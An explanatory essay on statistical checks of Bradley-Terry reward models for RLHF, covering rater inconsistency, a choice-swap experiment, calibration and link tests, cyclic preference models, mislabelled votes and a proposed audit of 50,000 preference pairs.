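Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 percent of prompts, but the effect appears smaller in their detailed results. They simulated panels of five raters. On 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent), panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different majority than panels drawn from all raters. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The 18.6 percent figure appears to combine the two results, which add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent.

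Removing raters at random would also flip some labels, particularly in PluriHarms, which deliberately includes many borderline prompts. The relevant number is how many more labels flip when the inconsistent raters are removed instead. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### Noise or inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different causes of inconsistency need different remedies. They say developers should exclude answers without a preference, improve questions that are sensitive to wording, and keep genuine disagreement. This is their reply to the objection that a better noise model, such as one with a separate error rate for each rater, could handle all the inconsistency. They accept that such models exist and that training on a 75 percent preference can be reasonable, but a developer can't tell from an error rate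 which remedy to use. This is a good reason to collect repeats, whatever the true rate of inconsistency. Their claim that inconsistency is biased towards lower harm ratings is weaker because it relies on variation between different prompts.

Another objection is that raters are not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear questions consistently, and that the inconsistencies depend on content and wording. Boerstler and colleagues' response times also count against inattention as the main explanation, at least for difficult choices about who should get a kidney. But some of the PRISM cases look like inattention, including the high scores for replies that only repeated the prompt.

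### When people defend a choice they did not make

A different kind of experiment tests whether people notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed each of 50 people 20 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, participants had to explain their preference on a page that showed only the answer they had selected. For four choices per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said they had selected it.

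Participants explicitly objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91 percent went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. AI raters classified the written explanations, with some manual checks.

| Explanation in a swapped trial | Trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the selected answer | 18 (9%) |
| Described the answer originally selected | 69 (34.5%) |
| Described the substituted answer | 42 (21%) |
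| Too vague to trace to either answer | 71 (35.5%) |

The experiment doesn't show that 91 percent of the original votes were meaningless. Participants voted before the swap and didn't compare the same pair again. Someone can have a good reason for choosing an answer and later forget which answer they chose, especially when the other is no longer visible. In 69 trials, participants gave reasons that matched their original choice. Others may have noticed the swap but said nothing because they assumed the website had made an error, and only an explicit objection counted as detection.

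The experiment does show that a rater's plausible explanation for a vote is poor evidence that the dataset recorded the vote correctly. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the answer substituted for it, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Asking raters to review or justify their recorded choices might therefore miss many labelling errors, which could affect a reward model trained on the data.

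Wu also argues that people construct preferences during the task, and cites an earlier experiment in which secretly swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. To test this for chatbot answers, researchers would need to show participants the same pairs again after a delay, both swapped and unswapped. If the swap changed their preferences, participants should return to their original choice less often on the swapped pairs. If the original votes were random, the two votes on unswapped pairs should agree close to 50 percent of the time.

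## Checking a fitted reward model for misfit

Most RLHF datasets have one vote per pair, which is too few to test a choice model on any single prompt. A reward model lets us pool votes across prompts, because one network computes all the scores. If it predicts a 70 percent chance that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer in each of thousands of pairs, we can check whether they did so about 70 percent of the time.

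Because training a reward model is a form of logistic regression, we can adapt many of the dozens of tests of fit that statisticians have developed for that method.

### Several assumptions at once

These tests check the choice model together with everything else that went into the predictions. Suppose a reward model gives its favourites an 80 percent chance of winning on some group of pairs, but raters choose them only 70 percent of the time. There are at least four possible explanations:

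- Some raters choose at random, so the real probabilities level off while the logistic curve keeps rising.
- The network misses something that raters care about, such as whether a program runs.
- The network has overfitted, meaning that it learned accidents of the training votes, and its score gaps are too large.
- The voting website recorded one in six of these votes the wrong way round.

Only the first explanation contradicts the Bradley-Terry model.

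Passing the test is also weak evidence for Bradley-Terry. With one pair of answers per prompt, any choice probabilities can be matched by some set of scores, so a flexible network can fit well even if raters' preferences would form cycles when they compared more answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry also holds if a dataset draws the winning and losing answers to each prompt independently from two sources. If a developer labels every answer from a strong language model as the winner over one from a weak model, the data will therefore fit Bradley-Terry exactly, even though no rater compared the answers.

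Pukdee and colleagues show that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, training moves the reward model toward the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The largest errors may therefore be on rare kinds of pairs.

### Why the deviance does not help

With many votes on each pair, the deviance compares the observed shares with the fitted probabilities. With one vote on each pair, the saturated model predicts every vote perfectly, and the deviance is just twice the total training loss:

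D = −2 Σ log p̂(winner, loser).

The lecture notes *Logistic regression* point out that this does not follow a chi-square distribution. It also hardly measures fit. Write Δ for the score of the first answer minus that of the second, y for the vote (1 if the rater chose the first answer, 0 otherwise) and p̂ for the fitted probability. If training has found the best weights for the network's last layer, without a penalty on their size, then

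Σ Δ(y − p̂) = 0.

Because Δ is the log-odds of p̂, we can use this equation to remove y from the deviance:

D = −2 Σ [p̂ log p̂ + (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂)].

The deviance now depends on the votes only through the fitted probabilities. If every p̂ is 0.75, the deviance is 1.12 per vote, and if every p̂ is 0.9, it is 0.65. A low deviance therefore means that the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which can happen whether or not the model is right.

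### Using votes the network has not seen

Because of the same equation, we can't detect overfitting from the training votes. If we multiply all the score gaps by a number b and choose the b that best fits the training votes, we always get 1, however badly the network has overfitted. On new votes, the best b for an overfitted network is usually below 1, because its score gaps are too large.

We therefore need scores from a network that was not trained on the votes used in the test. The simplest way to get them is to hold some prompts out of training. Cross-fitting uses the data more fully. We divide the prompts into five parts, train five networks, each on four of the parts, and score each part with the network that was not trained on it. Only score differences within a pair matter, so the five networks don't need a common zero point. All votes on a prompt should stay in the same part, since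 otherwise a network could be tested on answers it was trained on.

Held-out predictions can be too extreme even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right, because every estimated score contains some error. Retraining on different amounts of data can help identify the cause. If the calibration slope b moves toward 1 as the training set grows, overfitting is the likely explanation.

We also have to order the two answers in each pair without looking at the vote. If the chosen answer always comes first, every y is 1 and there is nothing to compare with the predictions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem, in which calibration diagrams covered only half of the probability range because the dataset always stored the preferred item second. Putting the higher-scoring answer first avoids this.

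### Grouping votes by predicted probability

A reward model is calibrated if the responses it scores higher win as often as it predicts. A reliability curve checks this by grouping pairs with similar predictions and plotting each group's observed share of wins against its average prediction. This invented example has 1,000 held-out pairs in five groups of 200.

| Predicted chance | Expected wins for the favourite | Observed wins | Contribution to the statistic |
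|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 110 | 107 | 0.2 |
| 65% | 130 | 121 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 150 | 137 | 4.5 |
| 85% | 170 | 154 | 10.0 |
| 95% | 190 | 177 | 17.8 |

The last column comes from a statistic that David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow proposed in 1980:

HL = Σ (observed − expected)² / [n p̄(1 − p̄)], taken over all groups,

where n is the number of pairs in a group and p̄ is their average prediction. Here HL is 34.3. Because the network never saw these votes, each group adds one degree of freedom, and the 5 percent threshold for five groups is 11.1. The test clearly rejects the predictions.

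Analysts who use the training votes usually subtract two from the number of groups to get the test's degrees of freedom. *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials* (2021) explains that Hosmer and Lemeshow based this approximate rule on simulations. The rule can fail in large samples. *A modified Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links* (2026) reports one simulation, with 20,000 records and many lopsided predictions, in which the usual threshold rejected a true model 11.7 percent of the time.

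Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed shares. In the example it is 5.4 percentage points. This error also has to be compared with a baseline, because chance alone would produce an average gap of about 2.2 points in groups of this size.

Grouping pairs only by predicted probability can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model gives the favoured answer a 70 percent chance of winning in each of 200 pairs. The favourite wins 80 times in the 100 pairs where it is the longer answer, and 60 times in the other 100. The total of 140 wins matches the prediction, so these pairs add nothing to the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic.

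*Chi-Square Diagnostic Tests for Econometric Models* (Andrews, 1988) extends Pearson's test to models that predict from measured attributes, and lets the analyst group the data by those attributes as well as by outcome. If we split the 200 pairs by whether the favourite is longer, each half adds 10²/21 to the statistic, for a total of 9.5 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.009). Andrews's theory also covers data used to fit the model, provided the estimates are approximately normal in large samples. That assumption is reasonable for a few weights on fixed features but doubtful for a whole neural network, which is another reason to use held-out votes.

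Trying many groupings and reporting the worst one would produce false alarms. *Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?* (2019) avoids this by searching one part of the data for the grouping that best exposes misfit and testing that grouping on another part. The groups can depend on variables that the model never used, such as the time of day when a rater voted.

### Testing the shape of the curve

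A link test checks whether the logistic curve correctly turns score gaps into probabilities. It fits a more flexible curve to the held-out votes, for example

log-odds of a vote for the first answer = bΔ + cΔ³,

and tests whether b is 1 and c is 0. A general link test would also include a constant and a Δ² term. For votes, these should be zero unless position matters, because swapping the two answers has to reverse the sign of the log-odds.

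In the table, a straight line with b = 0.70 (95 percent interval about 0.59 to 0.80) fits well. The likelihood-ratio statistic against b = 1 is about 28 on one degree of freedom. This test is more focused than HL and shows that the score gaps are too large by a roughly constant factor, as they would be with overfitting.

Random votes bend the curve instead. If raters flip a coin on 10 percent of votes, score gaps of 1 and 3 produce log-odds of 0.89 and 2.28. The ratio of log-odds to score gap falls from 0.89 to 0.76, so c is negative. c could also be negative because raters' tastes vary or because the network overfits mainly on lopsided pairs.

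*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) compared about 25 tests on simulated data with one outcome per case. Five tests, including a link test called GiViTI that uses a polynomial like the one above, detected errors more often than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. But when the researchers left interactions between attributes out of a model of birth weight, nearly every test missed the error. The simulations covered only ordinary logistic regressions with few attributes, so the ranking of tests may differ for neural networks.

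If raters like bullet points in instructions but dislike them in condolences, a reward model that gives bullet points the same small bonus everywhere will be wrong in both cases. It could still have a perfect reliability curve.

### Residuals by length, topic and rater

To find such errors, we can look at residuals, the differences y − p̂ between votes and predictions. The table lists some useful comparisons.

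| Feature | Wins to compare with the prediction | What a gap might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer answer | The network gives length too much or too little weight |
| Format | Answer with a list, headings or code | Raters' taste in formatting differs from what the network learned |
| Position | Answer shown first | Order affects votes |
| Topic | Favourite, within each topic | Raters agree less on this topic, or it has few training votes |
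| Rater | Favourite, for each rater | The rater has unusual tastes or votes carelessly |
| Answer source | Answers from each language model | The network misses something about that model's answers |

Both answers in a pair share a topic and a rater, so for each topic or rater we compare how often the favourite, the answer with the higher fitted reward, wins with how often the model predicts it will. For sources, we can also check pairs in which the same language model wrote both answers. If votes between similar answers are unusually decisive, as they seem to be on Chatbot Arena, the favourites in these pairs should win more often than predicted.

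To test a feature, let d be the difference between the two answers, such as 1 if the first is longer and −1 if it is shorter. Then

z = Σ d(y − p̂) / √[Σ d² p̂(1 − p̂)]

approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the predictions are right. Suppose that in 2,000 held-out pairs the model gives the longer answer a 56 percent chance on average, but it wins 59 percent of the time. If p̂(1 − p̂) averages 0.21, z is 2.9, which is strong evidence that the model underrates length.

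With many features, some will look significant by chance. Thirteen independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 49 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Another approach, described in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019), is to train a second model to predict the residuals from everything available. If it can predict them on separate data, the first model has missed something.

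A reward model with a residual of zero can still be biased. If raters favour long answers for bad reasons, a model that reproduces this preference will have no length residual.

### Comparing scores with a pairwise model

A pairwise model reads both answers and predicts the vote directly, so its predictions need not come from scores. If it predicts held-out votes better than a scoring model does, that might suggest that scores cannot describe the preferences.

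Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a compromise that gives each answer several numbers. In the simplest version, answer i has two numbers, a(i) and b(i), and

L(i,j) = a(i)b(j) − a(j)b(i).

If every b is 1, the model is Bradley-Terry with scores a. If the three points (a, b) are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, each answer beats the next with probability 0.70, so the preferences form a cycle. The model in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) has a similar purpose.

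Zhang and colleagues trained a scoring model and a more flexible model on about 80,000 preference pairs, then tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. With a small base network, average accuracy was 74.9 percent for the scoring model and 82.3 percent for the flexible one. With a larger network, the averages were 90.6 and 91.9 percent. The flexible model's figures are for the best of four versions at each size, but all four beat the scoring model.

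This gain doesn't show that no scoring function could fit the preferences, because RewardBench typically compares two answers per prompt, and some function could get every such pair right. It shows only that this scoring network did not learn such a function well enough to match the flexible model. The flexible model may be easier to train, and it has an extra component that changes the weight of its numbers from prompt to prompt. The gain was much smaller with the larger network, which suggests that cyclic preferences were not the main cause, since a better network should not make them go away.

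The researchers also built four datasets with deliberate cycles, for example by ranking honesty above truthfulness, truthfulness above helpfulness, and helpfulness above honesty. The flexible model's accuracy was 100 percent on all four, while the scoring model's was 50 to 63 percent. No scoring model could exceed 67 percent on balanced three-way cycles, because it can match at most two of the three preferences. The flexible model can therefore learn cycles, but these cycles came from the researchers' rules, not from raters.

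A more convincing test would use votes on all three pairs among three answers to each prompt. We could train both kinds of model on other prompts and compare their losses on these votes. Pairwise models that read the two answers in sequence can give different predictions when the order changes, so we should average their predictions over both orders before comparing. If the pairwise model has the lower loss, we could then use the least-squares method from HodgeRank to replace its log-odds with the closest ones that scores can produce. Its advantage should disappear if it came from cycles or other non-additive preferences, and remain if it came only from better estimates of the scores.

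*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of how people would rank films and political options. The predictions for separate pairs were well calibrated, but converting them into scores made them poorly calibrated. Scores may therefore distort some real preferences, although the data were rankings of a few fixed options rather than votes on chatbot answers.

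Better predictions may not produce a better language model either. Zhang and colleagues trained some language models with the flexible model and others with scores. In 12 matched comparisons on AlpacaEval, those trained with the flexible model always had higher win rates, but their answers were also always longer. After a correction for length, they did worse in 10 of the 12.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

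Recent studies mostly measure calibration against correct answers rather than human votes. Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four answers. Accurate models tended to be well calibrated, but this relationship was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. A model that correctly predicted a 60 to 40 split among raters would look underconfident on such a benchmark if the more popular answer was always correct.

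Measured calibration also depends on whether researchers adjust the predictions first. *WildReward* (2026) rescales the score gaps on half of the test pairs and measures calibration on the other half. This is sensible for someone who wants usable probabilities, but it removes the constant-factor error that a link test would detect.

Reward models can also be calibrated on one set of problems and overconfident on another. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied models that estimate, at each step of a solution, how likely it is to succeed. They were usually too optimistic, especially about hard problems and weaker language models. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge of mathematical answers was slightly underconfident on the full training set. On hard problems, it gave answers an average 28 percent chance of being correct, but only 17 percent were. It still ranked a correct answer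 above a wrong one 89 percent of the time, so checking only its rankings would have missed the overconfidence.

### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu found that participants often failed to notice that a website had swapped their choices, and also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 training votes in HH-RLHF and left the 8,552 test votes unchanged, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) several times for each share of reversed votes.

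| Training votes reversed | Accuracy lost | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

As the share of wrong votes rose, accuracy barely changed at first, but the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank quickly. Wu estimates that the gap halved for DeBERTa when 16.3 percent of votes were wrong, and for Gemma when 32.6 percent were.

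Simple arithmetic explains most of this pattern. If a share ε of votes is reversed at random, a true probability p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With 10 percent reversed, a 75 percent preference becomes 70 percent. The favourite stays the same, but the score gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. A network that learned these probabilities exactly would lose half its average gap by the time 25 percent of votes were reversed, so Gemma's gap shrank less than this calculation predicts.

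The correlation with length suggests that the networks relied more on length as the votes became less informative. With half the votes reversed, the labels contained no information about preferences, yet the rank correlation between score and length reached 0.39. Raters may also prefer longer answers, so a correlation between score and length is not a residual check.

Two tests detected the corruption. Wu used Rastogi and colleagues' two-sample test to compare the choices of five clean and five corrupted networks. The difference was significant even at 10 percent corruption. McNemar's test, which needs only one network of each kind, detected 10 percent corruption in 64 percent of comparisons and 20 percent corruption in all of them. But both tests need a network trained on votes known to be clean, so a developer who has only the corrupted dataset can't use them.

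A calibration test on held-out votes from the same dataset would not expose recording errors, because those votes contain the same errors. Suppose the favourite in a pair really wins 75 percent of votes, but 10 percent of votes are recorded wrongly. The favourite then wins 70 percent of the recorded votes, which is also what the network learns to predict. A small set of new votes, collected in the same way but with each recorded choice verified, could expose the errors, because the favourite would win 75 percent of them. If all pairs were like this one, detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about 640 verified votes.

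## Which misfits matter before training

A goodness-of-fit test will reject any simple choice model if the dataset has enough votes, and will reject none if it has too few. A developer deciding whether to train on a dataset therefore needs to know how large the misfit is and how much harm it could do.

### Testing against a tolerance

An effect size measures misfit in units that do not depend on the number of votes, such as percentage points of choice probability. For a whole dataset, one can use Makur and Singh's distance to the nearest Bradley-Terry model.

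An equivalence test checks whether a misfit is small enough to ignore. The developer sets a tolerance in advance, and the null hypothesis is that the misfit is at least that large. At the 5 percent level, the misfit counts as small enough if its 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance.

Suppose a reward model predicts that the responses it scores higher will win 70 percent of votes in a group of held-out pairs, and the developer accepts errors of up to 3 percentage points.

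| Votes | Observed share | p-value for exactly 70% | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 71% | 0.66 | 67.3 to 74.7% | Too few votes to tell |
| 400 | 75% | 0.03 | 71.4 to 78.6% | Wrong, perhaps by less than 3 points |
| 20,000 | 71% | 0.002 | 70.5 to 71.5% | Wrong, but within the tolerance |
| 20,000 | 75% | below 0.001 | 74.5 to 75.5% | Wrong by more than the tolerance |

An ordinary test passes the model in the first row and rejects it in the third, although only the third row shows that the model is good enough. If the prediction were exactly right, about 2,000 votes would give an 80 percent chance of showing that the error is within 3 points.

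Makur and Singh's test also has a tolerance, but it is the smallest misfit the test should detect. The null hypothesis is still that Bradley-Terry holds exactly, so passing the test does not establish equivalence.

How much misfit to tolerate depends on how hard the developer will optimize. The difference between 70 and 73 percent is 0.147 in log-odds. RLHF multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(score gap/β), so an error of that size in the score gap changes the trained model's odds by 16 percent when β is 1, but more than fourfold when β is 0.1.

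### What the fit recovers when the model is false

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the choice of pairs affects how precisely we can estimate the scores, but not which scores we are estimating. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the fitted scores approach the true ones for a wide range of comparison graphs.

If the model is false, there are no true scores to find. As Pukdee and colleagues show, training then looks for the scores that minimize

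Σ n(i,j) × [p log(p/p̂) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂))], taken over all compared pairs,

where n(i,j) is the number of votes on the pair, p is the true choice probability and p̂ is the fitted one. The bracket measures how far p̂ is from p. The weights n(i,j) come from the developer's choice of pairs, so a different choice can change the scores and even their order.

Suppose raters choose A over B 55 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 60 percent. A mix of consistent rankings can produce these probabilities, and the majorities rank A first, B second and C third.

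| Votes on A against B, relative to each other pair | Fitted probability of A over B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 43% | B |
| Three times as many | 50% | A and B tie |
| Ten times as many | 53% | A |

The raters are the same in every row. More votes would not settle the question either, because the scores would only get closer to the values for that mix of pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues illustrate this limit with two simulated populations that have the same closest Bradley-Terry scores, although only one population follows the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of votes rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached those closest scores in both populations. The average error in the choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry population, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the other.

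Limits on the network can cause a similar problem even if the votes follow Bradley-Terry exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The language model has a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. If most votes compare the first answer with the third, direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the first answer and lowers the second, the best one, which leaves the model worse than it was before training.

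Developers should therefore use training pairs that contain the kinds of answers the trained model will have to choose between. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity called connectivity, which is high if any two reward models that disagree about the test answers also disagree about the training pairs. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, using another reward model to supply the correct labels. HH-RLHF had about a fifth of the connectivity of SHP, a dataset of online comments, and training on it gave 74.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.4 percent for SHP. Connectivity did not fully determine accuracy, since UltraFeedback's own training pairs had lower connectivity than SHP's but gave 82.2 percent.

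Pukdee and colleagues also describe a warning sign that can be spotted without running a test. If someone wrote the chosen answers by editing the rejected ones, the two are not independent, and Bradley-Terry may be wrong for those pairs. The model can also hold without independence, so this is only a reason to look more closely.

### When the ranking changes

B comes first in the top row of the table because the fit ranks options by average win rate when every pair has the same number of votes. B's average win rate is 67.5 percent and A's is 57.5 percent, even though a majority prefers A to each of its rivals.

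Other ways of fitting the model can break this link. Makur and Singh rank options using the random walk from their test. They construct cases with n options, all compared with each other, in which this ranking and the average-win ranking disagree on the order of two options. In these cases, the distance from Bradley-Terry is at most of order 1/√n. The smallest distance any test can reliably detect is also of order 1/√n when the number of votes per pair is fixed, so a misfit near the limit of detection can make the two rankings disagree.

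The result is less serious than it may appear, because it does not apply to maximum likelihood with balanced votes and because the two options in the construction have similar average win rates. Their expected numbers of wins against all the other options differ by a constant, so the gap in their average win rates shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of options. With 100 options, a gap of one win is about one percentage point.

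A developer who wants A to come first can change the labels instead of the model. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that with one vote per pair, the fit gives the top score to any answer that beat all the others. Where pairs have several votes, they suggest replacing the votes with the majority's choice, which would put A first in the example. But this makes A's 55 percent majority over B count as much as B's 90 percent majority over C, so the sizes of the score gaps are no longer meaningful. When only one vote was collected per pair, the guarantee applies to the recorded votes, not to what most raters prefer. An answer that 75 percent of raters prefer to each of two rivals will win both votes only about 56 percent of the time.

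### Is the right order enough?

One counterargument is that wrong probabilities do no harm if the answers are in the right order. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of their 2024 paper, argues that a reward model only has to learn the true scores up to an order-preserving (monotonic) transformation.

This is correct for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. For RLHF with a penalty, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores in the right order make the ideal trained model better on average than the starting model, but it does not prove that the trained model is the best available.

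The sizes of the gaps between scores can matter because a language model is a distribution over answers. Suppose three answers have true scores of 2, 1.2 and 0. A model that always gives the second answer averages 1.2, and one that gives the first and third equally often averages 1. Learned scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 keep the answers in order, but the models' averages become 0.5 and 1, which reverses their ranking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that multiplying all expected rewards by a positive constant and adding another constant preserves the order of such models. Monotonic transformations in general can change that order, as the learned scores do here.

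Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the argument in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They used a strong reward model in place of human preferences. They then shrank the gaps between its scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little across the answers the language model was likely to write. They compared it with five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the language model's own answers.

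The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones, even though the researchers had put all the reward models on a common scale. Across reward models, the gain after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with the variation in scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. These figures are rough because there were so few reward models. Accuracy still mattered over longer training, because the gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

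Hard optimization also makes ranking mistakes more harmful, by an amount that depends on the score gap. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer with 0.1 percent probability, and all other answers are good and equally scored. The reward model wrongly scores the bad answer one point above them. After ideal training, the bad answer's probability is 0.27 percent with β = 1, 13 percent with β = 0.2 and 96 percent with β = 0.1. If the mistaken gap were 0.1 points instead of 1, the probability with β = 0.1 would be only 0.27 percent.

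Training seems less sensitive to the exact scale of some rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) varied the calibration of a reward for fast programs and found that results differed no more than they did between repeated runs. But that reward came from running the programs, so it didn't have the kind of errors that human votes introduce.

A developer who trusts the order of the scores but not the gaps between them can use only the order. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its rank among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves this rank unchanged. However, a trivial difference between two answers can then count as much as a serious one.

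### Models for cyclic preferences

Scores in any form are the wrong tool if preferences are truly cyclic. The model by Zhang and colleagues, which gives each answer several numbers, can represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that with only two numbers per answer, it cannot represent a cycle together with another answer that beats everything in it. Their hybrid model adds the two kinds of preference:

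log-odds of i over j = s(i) − s(j) + c(i,j),

where c(i,j) is a cyclic term computed from several further numbers for each answer. A large enough score can put one answer above a cycle, whatever happens within the cycle.

They trained all three kinds of model on the same votes and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The table gives the average accuracy of the best version of each kind.

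| Base network | Bradley-Terry | Zhang and colleagues' model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains, like those on the original RewardBench, are not evidence that human preferences are cyclic. They are also similar in size to the effects of design details, since removing single components of the hybrid changed its average by −1.1 to +0.6 points. With Llama, the reported advantage on questions with several equally good answers was one point (74.5 against 73.5 percent), which matches one extra success in 102. The cyclic term also seems to have learned some of the ordinary ranking, since its numbers did not average to zero as the theory requires.

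The hybrid did learn cycles in artificial data that the researchers built from UltraFeedback ratings. They also used it to train language models, with a method that emphasizes the scores at first and gives the cyclic term more weight later. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with an AI judge, a model trained this way won 46.8 percent of comparisons, against 40.9 percent for one trained with Bradley-Terry and the standard method. The two models differed in both preference model and training method. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, the new training method alone accounted for 1.75 points.

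A developer has a good reason to use a model with a cyclic part if raters repeat their cycles, or if the model predicts votes on closed triads better than a scoring model does and the advantage comes from the cyclic part. A higher benchmark score may be reason enough to use the model, but the score is weak evidence about the raters.

### From pattern to response

The same misfit can have several causes, and the right response depends on which it is.

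| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed long-range odds: lopsided pairs are closer to even than the scores imply | Random votes; raters with different tastes; a flatter noise curve | Repeats by identified raters | Collect more careful votes, give groups separate scores, or change the curve |
| Stable cycles | Pooled raters or criteria; truly cyclic preferences | Each rater judges all three pairs twice | Separate the groups or criteria; use a cyclic model only if individual cycles recur |
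| Over-decisive votes between similar answers | Easier comparisons; strengths shared across prompts | Triads on one prompt, with two answers from one language model | Add a decisiveness factor, or sample all pairs the same way |
| Group differences | Different tastes; different readings of the question; careless votes in one group | A scale factor for one group; repeats; asking raters what they meant | Give groups separate scores, or rewrite the question and collect again |
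| Position effects | A habit of choosing one side; better answers shown first more often | Random order and swapped repeats | Randomize the order and add an order term |
| Low repeat agreement | Close answers; no preference; unclear wording; order | Exact, swapped and reworded repeats; a "no opinion" option | Keep close calls; otherwise fix the question and collect new votes |

New data are necessary when the votes do not record a preference, or when the dataset lacks the information to interpret them. No model can recover a rater's opinion from a random vote, or correct for position if the dataset doesn't include the order in which the answers appeared. A new model helps when the votes do record preferences but one score per answer cannot describe them, for example because raters have lasting differences in taste, or because the same rater repeatedly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

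Many of the model changes are small, such as adding the terms for ties and order effects described earlier. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) also lists extensions that account for characteristics of the raters or options.

Compressed odds may need no change if the developer plans only best-of-N sampling and the model ranks the responses correctly. Group differences deserve attention even when the overall misfit is tiny, because the errors may fall mostly on a minority of raters.

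### A proposed audit for 50,000 pairs

The following plan is a proposal based on the methods in earlier sections, not an established procedure. Suppose a developer can pay for 50,000 votes and had planned to collect one on each of 50,000 pairs. That spreads the votes widely but leaves no repeated votes for testing the model's fit. Designs that are efficient for estimation often have this weakness. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) cites a result that the smallest efficient design for estimating Bradley-Terry scores makes every comparison only once.

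The audit reserves 18 percent of the budget.

| Part | Design | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed triads with replicate votes | 100 random prompts with three answers each; 20 raters per prompt judge all three pairs | 6,000 |
| Repeats | 10 of the 20 raters judge the same pairs again, with other questions in between | 3,000 |
| Ordinary pairs | One vote on each of 41,000 pairs | 41,000 |

In each triad, two answers come from one language model and the third from another. Half the repeats, chosen at random, reverse the order of the answers. For each vote, the dataset records the rater, the order of the answers, the time and any tie. The developer gives up about 8,700 distinct pairs, but can still train on the audit votes afterwards.

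The developer should collect the audit votes first, so that it can fix the question or the website before buying the other 41,000. The table gives approximate sensitivities at 80 percent power unless otherwise noted.

| Order | Check | Votes | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of votes for the first answer | 6,000 | A departure of 1.8 points from 50 percent |
| 2 | Agreement on repeats, same order against reversed | 3,000 | A difference of 5 points |
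| 3 | Choice probabilities of two equal groups of raters | 6,000 | A typical difference of 10 points per pair |
| 4 | Log-odds around the triads | 6,000 | A typical Bradley-Terry error of 4 points per pair |
| 5 | Decisiveness of pairs from one language model | 6,000 | A factor of 1.37 about two times in three, if scores differ by half a point |
| 6 | Cycles that a rater repeats | 6,000 | True cycles in about a tenth of cases |
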